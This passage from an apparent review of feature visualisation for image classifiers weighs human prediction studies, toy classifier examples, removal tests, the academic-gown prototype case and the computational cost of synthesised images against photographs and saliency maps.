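The theorems describe the worst case. They prove that some other function could have the same visualisation and behave differently, but do not establish how often training produces one. That function may also need a larger network than the one under study, since the theorems allow networks of any size. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple, so training could plausibly produce similar functions, but they leave open how likely this is.

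Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two models can agree on every test image and still differ on a future one. The comparison holds if we demand certainty, but a test set puts a statistical limit on the error rate for other images from the same source. Knowing the classifier's highest score gives no comparable limit.

In theory, synthesising several images would not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that two functions can share five or ten local maxima and still differ near those points. The same argument applies to the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly.

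One of their experiments offers limited support for the idea that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction as an image was optimised. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps tended to be the ones people had interpreted better in an earlier study (a rank correlation of −0.36). But a second measure of simplicity, which followed the whole path of the optimisation, had almost no correlation with how well people had interpreted the units (0.02).

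### Whether synthesised images help people predict activations

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict how channels inside Inception-V1 respond to photographs. The images would not help if they had nothing to do with those responses. Participants saw reference images for a channel, either synthesised images or photographs from ImageNet, and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Guessing would have been right half the time.

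In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with real photographs. They were also more confident with real photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment varied the reference images shown to 23 participants. With one strongly activating reference, participants were right 64% of the time if it was synthesised and 73% if it was real. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating references, they were right 72% of the time if the images were synthesised and 91% if they were real. Extra images helped more when they were real. Experts in convolutional networks did no better than other participants. Channels that the researchers had chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones, so the weaker results for synthesised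 images were not simply due to a poor choice of channels.

The 82% and 72% results count against the strongest reading of Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion, because participants clearly learned something from the synthesised images about how the network responds to photographs. The results do not contradict the theorems, because a person can interpret a channel correctly from its synthesised image even if the same interpretation would be wrong for another function with the same image.

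However, Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing the new photographs from those with the most extreme activations. They wanted to measure the best performance people could reach with the reference images. Real references may also have had an advantage because the photographs to be judged were real too. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on real photographs by arguing that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images.

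Supporters of activation maximisation could object that its real strength is separating causes from coincidences. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so real examples may not show which of the two a channel responds to. A synthesised image could show the eye alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

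The researchers made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square region in each. One square reduced the channel's activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly. Each person saw only one kind of reference.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
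|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Real photographs, blurred except for the most important region | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthesised images helped slightly, but no more than real ones. Always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object was less hidden did almost as well, scoring 63% without any references. The researchers themselves scored only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness or confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the low scores.

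The advantage of real photographs disappeared in this experiment, although Zimmermann and colleagues had reproduced it online with Borowski and colleagues' original task. This is possibly because participants in the original task could look for a photograph that resembled the references as a whole, which does not help when both options are copies of the same photograph. Some of the earlier gap may therefore reflect how easily people match real photographs, more than what the photographs show about the channel.

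The covered squares were all the same size and shape, which limits how precisely the experiment could isolate a cause. A 90-by-90-pixel square may hide an eye and much of the face. Participants also did better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more, so some of the pairs may have been too hard.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the original task to nine networks in a much larger replication, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 participants. Participants answered about 80% of questions correctly with real photographs, which were more helpful than synthesised images in every network tested with both. The researchers did not synthesise images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they found no method they considered sound.

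Adversarial training made ResNet-50's synthesised images substantially more useful, but real photographs were still far more useful. People tended to do worse with synthesised images from networks that classified more accurately. This may be partly because researchers had developed most of the synthesis method's settings for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted two of the most important settings for each network, but not the whole procedure. People did much worse when the researchers used photographs with less extreme activations, so even the results for real photographs overstate how well people understood the units.

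All of these human studies used versions of the method from *Feature Visualization*, and newer methods produce clearer pictures. In 2025, Görgün and colleagues' user studies of VITAL found that people could recognise and describe its images more easily, but recognising an image is a different task from predicting the network's response. A person might recognise a synthesised zebra at once and still be unable to predict whether covering its mane would lower the score. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the covered squares using VITAL's images.

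The prediction studies also concerned units inside the network, and participants had to work out from the references what those units meant. With a class score, people already know the class name. Someone who sees the word "zebra" could probably pick out the zebra photograph without a synthesised image, so a useful test for classes would need a question that the name does not answer, such as whether grass raises the score.

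## What a synthesised image says about a class, and what it saves

Even if a synthesised image had the highest possible class score and the network processed it just as it processes photographs, the image would show only what raises the score. This may include features that the class does not require.

The three-feature classifier's score, $a(b+c)$ for stripes, mane and grass, peaks at 2 for the input (1, 1, 1), so a perfect synthesised image would show a striped animal with a mane, standing on grass. Stripes are the only feature the class always requires. The mane and the grass both appear because each adds 1 to the score and the optimisation continues past the threshold of 1.

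A penalty on the number of features does not solve the problem. If each feature costs $\lambda$, the objective becomes

$$a(b+c) - \lambda(a+b+c)$$

The full image scores $2 - 3\lambda$, the image with stripes and a mane scores $1 - 2\lambda$, and a blank image scores 0. The full image is best until $\lambda$ reaches 2/3, and the blank image is best after that, so no value of $\lambda$ removes only the grass.

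If the network assigns a synthesised image to a class and the image lacks some feature, the class does not require that feature. Any photograph that the network assigns to the class supports the same conclusion, and photographs are often more informative. A photograph with stripes and a mane but no grass shows that grass is not required. The synthesised image cannot show this, because it contains every feature that helps. It also doesn't show whether a missing feature would lower the score or have no effect.

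### Removing features from the synthesised image

Editing the synthesised image reveals more than looking at it. For the three-feature classifier, the image loses its label only when the stripes are removed, and this one image is enough to show that the label requires stripes. Any other image without stripes contains at most a mane and grass, so it cannot score higher than the synthesised image without its stripes. The same argument holds for every classifier in which adding a feature never lowers the score.

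Convolutional networks offer no such guarantee. Imagine a classifier that also recognises distant herds, in which nobody can see the stripes. Let $h$ stand for a distant herd, and let the score be

$$s = 2ab(1-h) + h(1-a)$$

The highest score is 2, for an image with stripes and a mane but no herd. The class does not require stripes, because a herd without visible stripes scores 1 and gets the label "zebra". But removing the stripes from the highest-scoring image lowers its score to 0, which on its own suggests that the class requires them.

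### What several facets add

A second synthesised image could correct this mistake. If the optimisation starts from a picture of a herd, the image remains a herd, because adding stripes would lower the score. It shows another facet of the class, one without stripes. Only features present in every facet can be requirements, so each new facet can shorten the list of possible requirements.

Facets do not help with the classifier $a(b+c)$. Adding grass raises the score when a run starts from stripes and a mane, as does adding a mane when it starts from stripes and grass. Both runs end at (1, 1, 1), so the two combinations that make a zebra never appear as separate images.

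Methods that start from clusters of photographs are also limited to the facets those photographs contain. Even if ten synthesised images all show stripes, the class might have another facet that no one has photographed.

Separating facets reveals things that a single image does not show. Görgün and colleagues clustered 1,000 image patches for internal channels of ResNet-50 and synthesised an image for each cluster. One channel responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another to both mattresses and racing cars. They also used CRAFT, the concept extraction method, to find the five leading concepts for several classes. For "rabbit", these were face, ear, fur, grass and "surface". The list is a good source of hypotheses, but it does not show whether the network would still recognise a rabbit without the grass.

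Once its optimisation has found words that raise a class score, *DEXTER* tests them by generating 100 different images with Stable Diffusion from a prompt containing those words. It then counts how many the classifier assigns to the class. All the images for "tiger" activated the class. "Snorkel" was harder, and DEXTER's prompt produced many more successful images than the alternatives, partly because it included other things the classifier responds to. As with the stacked crops of Herdt and Otero Baguer, a high count shows that the words are usually enough to produce the class, but not that the class requires them.

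### Removal tests on real photographs

Testing whether a feature is necessary for a class means removing it from photographs that the network assigns to that class. If even one photograph keeps its label, the feature is not necessary.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) warns that removing or modifying features can change the distribution of the inputs and confound the result. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a control for this. The researchers make four versions of each photograph, each with a different area blurred: the target patch, a larger region around it, a random patch elsewhere or a larger random region. For each version, they record the class score, the probability, the lead over other classes and whether the prediction changes.

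If blurring the neck lowers the zebra score by 3 and blurring a random region lowers it by 1, the neck accounts for a difference of 2. The random region is a useful but incomplete control, because it may fall on the sky, where blurring changes almost nothing, whereas blurring the neck produces an animal unlike any in the training set.

The aircraft researchers also suppress the matching feature inside the network, without changing the photograph. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applies this approach to whole classes, switching off one unit at a time and measuring the fall in accuracy for each class. If accuracy on zebra photographs fell from 80% to 50% with a stripe-detecting unit off, the unit would clearly matter for the class, but the network would still recognise half of the photographs without it. The test measures the importance of the unit,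 not of stripes, since other units may respond to stripes too.

Removing features one at a time can miss a requirement that any one of several features can meet. The three-feature classifier requires stripes and either a mane or grass, which can only be discovered by testing combinations of features. Five candidate features have 31 combinations, and twelve have 4,095.

The problem is likely to be common in convolutional networks. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided photographs into patches, usually on a coarse grid such as 7 by 7. They searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original probability when the rest of the photograph was blank or blurred. A few patches were enough for traditional convolutional networks, and several different sets were each sufficient. For one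 photograph of a harvester, three small sets gave 117%, 135% and 116% of the probability that the whole photograph gave.

Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour disjunctive, because the sets work like alternatives joined by "or". Transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, tended to combine evidence from more parts of the image. If a disjunctive network still gives the same label after someone covers one part of an object, that part may still be important, because another set of patches can be enough to produce the label.

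These small sets also efficiently show what a class does not require. If a few patches of a zebra's flank are enough for the network to assign the label, the class does not require a mane, legs or grass. This conclusion assumes that a mostly blank photograph is a fair test of the network.

### The academic gown and the mortarboard

Tagade and Rumbelow used prototypes to predict how ResNet-18 would behave on new photographs. Their prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned ones. To test this, they collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet and tried to match them in quality, setting and size.

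The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much weaker face than the one for "academic gown". This led to their second prediction, that the network would often mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph also contained a face. None of the photographs with faces contained a gown.

| Photographs | Correctly classified | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
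|---|---|---|---|
| Gown, lighter-skinned wearer | 72.5% | 0.62 | – |
| Gown, darker-skinned wearer | 60% | 0.54 | – |
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both results went in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the gown is weak. With 50 photographs in each group, the difference in accuracy and its 95% confidence interval are

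$$0.125 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{50} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} = 0.125 \pm 0.184$$

The interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points, so it includes zero. The two-sided p-value is about 0.18. If the true accuracies were 72.5% and 60%, a study would need about 220 photographs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The reported accuracy of 72.5% also does not fit the stated sample, since 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. Groups of 40 would fit both figures, with 29 and 24 correct, and would widen the interval slightly, to between −8 and +33 points. Tagade and Rumbelow do not explain the discrepancy.

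The same figures are much stronger evidence that the network does not require a lighter-skinned face to predict "academic gown", however prominent that face is in the prototype. The network correctly classified 60% of the photographs of darker-skinned wearers. It is still uncertain whether lighter skin makes the label more likely. Matched photographs can still differ in lighting or in the contrast between the face and the gown, so changing only the skin tone within each photograph would be a better test.

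The mortarboard result is more convincing. The gap is 21.8 points, and the probability of "academic gown", the mistake that the prototypes suggested, rose from 0.05 to 0.25. But Tagade and Rumbelow do not give the sizes of these two groups, and neither percentage is possible with 50 photographs. With about 50 in each, the interval would run from roughly 7 to 36 points. However, a group could have had as few as 13 photographs, since 12 correct out of 13 also gives 92.3%, and that would leave much more doubt.

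Photographs with a face usually show the cap on someone's head, while those without a face may show the cap alone and close up. The network could therefore be responding to the size or angle of the cap rather than the face. Covering the face in the same photographs would help to separate the two explanations. Recording the raw scores would also show whether the face lowers the mortarboard score or only raises the gown score.

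In both cases, the hypothesis came from the prototype and was tested on labelled photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow describe the insights as independent of data, which is true of the hypotheses but not of the evidence for them. They also inspected the ImageNet training set and found that lighter-skinned people were indeed over-represented. Because of the prototypes, they knew what to look for, which is an advantage over browsing photographs without a question in mind. But two successful predictions about two related classes do not show how often a prototype would suggest something false.

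### What synthesis saves

Synthesising a prototype takes 512 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. Making gradient maps for 1,300 photographs of the same class takes 1,300 such steps, about 2.5 times as many. RISE, which uses masking, would need 5.2 million forward passes for the same photographs. That is about 10,000 times the number of steps for the prototype, though each pass takes less compute than a step because there is no backward pass.

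These ratios leave out the one-off search over 125 combinations of transformations, which takes 64,000 steps, or 512 for each combination. The number of search steps per class depends on how many classes someone studies. The table assumes 1,300 photographs in every class unless it gives another number. It leaves out the initial balancing stage of Prototype Generation because the paper does not say how long that stage lasts.

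| Approach | Passes for one class | Passes for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | 1,300 | 1.3 million |
| Gradient maps of 100 photographs per class | 100 | 100,000 |
| RISE | 5.2 million | 5.2 billion |
| One prototype per class, including the search | 64,512 | 576,000 |
| Ten prototypes per class, including the search | 69,120 | 5.18 million |

If the search is counted, prototypes need fewer passes than gradient maps only when at least 82 classes are studied. Looking for ten facets per class removes this advantage. A sample of 100 photographs is often enough to find the common features of a class, and it needs about a fifth as many passes as a single prototype, even if the search is not counted.

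Some passes also take longer than others. VITAL needs about 40 seconds to synthesise one class image, while Grad-CAM, at its reported speed, would produce 1,300 maps in 26 seconds. These measurements come from different studies and possibly different hardware, but they give little reason to choose synthesis for its speed. Synthesis saves a lot of computation only compared with masking and other methods that need many passes per photograph.

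How much data a synthesised image saves depends on the method. Prototype Generation used 100 goldfish photographs for tuning and needs none for new classes, which is valuable when the training photographs are private or no longer available. VITAL needs 50 reference photographs per class, or 50,000 for ImageNet. These can come from the test set instead of the training set, but when Görgün and colleagues did this, CLIP recognised 61.6% of the synthesised images instead of 66.6%. Whatever the method, someone has to find and label photographs to test a hypothesis, and the gown hypothesis took 100.

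Synthesis saves the most in human viewing time. At the pace participants reached with MorphoSHAP's heatmaps, looking once at one image for each of 1,000 classes would take just under two hours, compared with about 2,450 hours for 1,300 maps per class. Aggregated maps and concept crops also save much of this time, so it is fairest to compare one synthesised image with a short table or six crops. Synthesis saves less time over these, but it needs no list of named parts and can show a combination of features that nobody thought to list.

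### Explaining one image by synthesis

Suppose the network labels a photograph of a barber shop "truck". An image synthesised for the class "truck" may show wheels and a cab, neither of which is in the photograph, so it does not explain the mistake. A saliency map would show only where in the photograph the evidence for "truck" is.

One possible solution is to start the optimisation from the photograph instead of noise. The simplest version fails because, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes, it easily produces adversarial examples. A picture of a school bus may change too little for a person to notice, while the network's label changes to "ostrich".

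*Feature Accentuation* (2024) adds constraints that make the changes visible and keep them close to the original photograph. For a photograph $I_0$, the method looks for

$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\ \left[S_c(\tau(I)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(I)) - f_\ell(\tau(I_0))\rVert\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations at an early layer. The penalty grows as the activations differ more from those of the original. The algorithm optimises waves instead of pixels. In the main experiments, it takes 100 steps with 16 random transformations per step, so one photograph needs 1,600 forward and backward passes.

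The penalty compares activations because differences between pixels are a poor measure of visible change. For example, an image with alternating stripes of two slightly different greys is closer, pixel by pixel, to a plain image of either shade than the two plain images are to each other, though a person would pick the striped one as the odd one out. A penalty on pixels therefore led the optimisation to spread faint patterns over the whole photograph, while a penalty on early activations led it to change mainly the relevant objects.

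For the barber shop, accentuating "truck" turned the wrinkled curtain into something like the side of a truck. In another example, the network labelled a picture of archery "chainsaw". The accentuated image suggested that the orange-tipped arrows resembled the handle and their grey shafts resembled the blade. Each explanation marks a location in one photograph and shows what the network may be detecting there.

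However, accentuation can add features that the photograph never had. *Feature Accentuation* demonstrates this with a photograph of an iguana accentuated for the class "school bus", one of the classes whose scores the iguana lowers most. The image acquired features of a school bus, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected them in the original photograph. A photograph that already shows the class perfectly can remain unchanged, because the optimisation has nothing to improve.

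The classifier $a(b+c)$ has the same problem. If the starting image has stripes and grass but no mane, adding a mane of strength $t$ raises the score by $t$ and the penalty by $\lambda t$, so the optimisation adds a full mane whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The mane did not contribute to the original label, because the starting image did not contain one.

The proposed remedy uses a saliency map as a mask. The researchers make maps for many photographs and choose two percentiles of all the attributions. The mask hides regions below the lower percentile, fully shows those above the upper one and partly shows those in between. If the percentiles correspond to attributions of 2 and 6, a region with an attribution of 4 is half visible. Because all the photographs share the same scale, a map can be entirely dark when the feature is absent.

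The mask can be no better than the saliency map it is made from. In the example with the added mane, gradient times input would hide the mane, but the plain gradient would reveal it.

The researchers also tested whether the network processes accentuated images as it does natural photographs. They accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes towards their own labels. With a suitable $\lambda$, the accentuated images' activations matched those of other photographs of the class more closely than those photographs' activations matched one another. This is encouraging, but each image began as a photograph of the right class. The test did not cover misclassified photographs accentuated towards the wrong class, where the method would be most useful.

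A human experiment used photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 but differed from the channel's strongest example. Participants chose which of two similar image crops activated the channel. They were right 58.4% of the time when shown accentuated images, 55.9% when shown the strongest example and 50.3% with no explanation, which is close to chance. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but also gives a standard error of about 5 points for each average. With errors that large, the 2.5-point difference between accentuated images and the strongest example would be far from significant, so the p-value and the standard errors probably come from different calculations. Even at face value, the gain over a real example is small.

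Later methods combine the two kinds of explanation in other ways. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) presents PullbackAscent, which also starts from a photograph but changes the backward pass instead of adding a penalty. An ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU unit whose sum is below zero. PullbackAscent lets part of the signal through, depending on how close the unit is to switching on. For example, a unit with a sum of −0.1 might pass 46% of the signal. The network's forward pass and predictions stay the same.

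The method usually takes about 5 steps, or 10 for the published pictures, so it needs much less computation than feature accentuation. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the method with gradient ascent on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and it had better average results on all five main measures for each of three networks. The pictures show clear ostrich necks, eyes and beaks on photographs that contain no ostrich, which they present as a strength. These features do help to show what the network associates with "ostrich", but as an explanation of the original photograph, such a picture carries the same risk as the school bus and iguana examples.

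*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* identifies the neurons that contributed to a network's prediction for a photograph, then synthesises an image that maximises the sum of their activations. The photograph determines which neurons to explain, but not what the synthesised image looks like. If one of those neurons responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, the synthesised image may show a burrito even though the photograph contains a dog.

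*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) connects the two kinds of explanation without synthesising an image. It labels each internal feature vector with the pixels that produced it in a photograph, then uses the labelled vectors to describe what the network encodes across a dataset. This is particularly relevant to transformers, where the evidence for a feature may lie far from the position at which the feature is most active.

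*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs a photograph with two reconstructions, one with a chosen feature turned down and one with it turned up. The viewer looks for a property that changes consistently between them and matches the highlighted region of the original. The version with the feature turned up resembles an accentuated image. Running the classifier on the version with it turned down could also serve as a removal test, provided the reconstruction kept everything else in the photograph the same.
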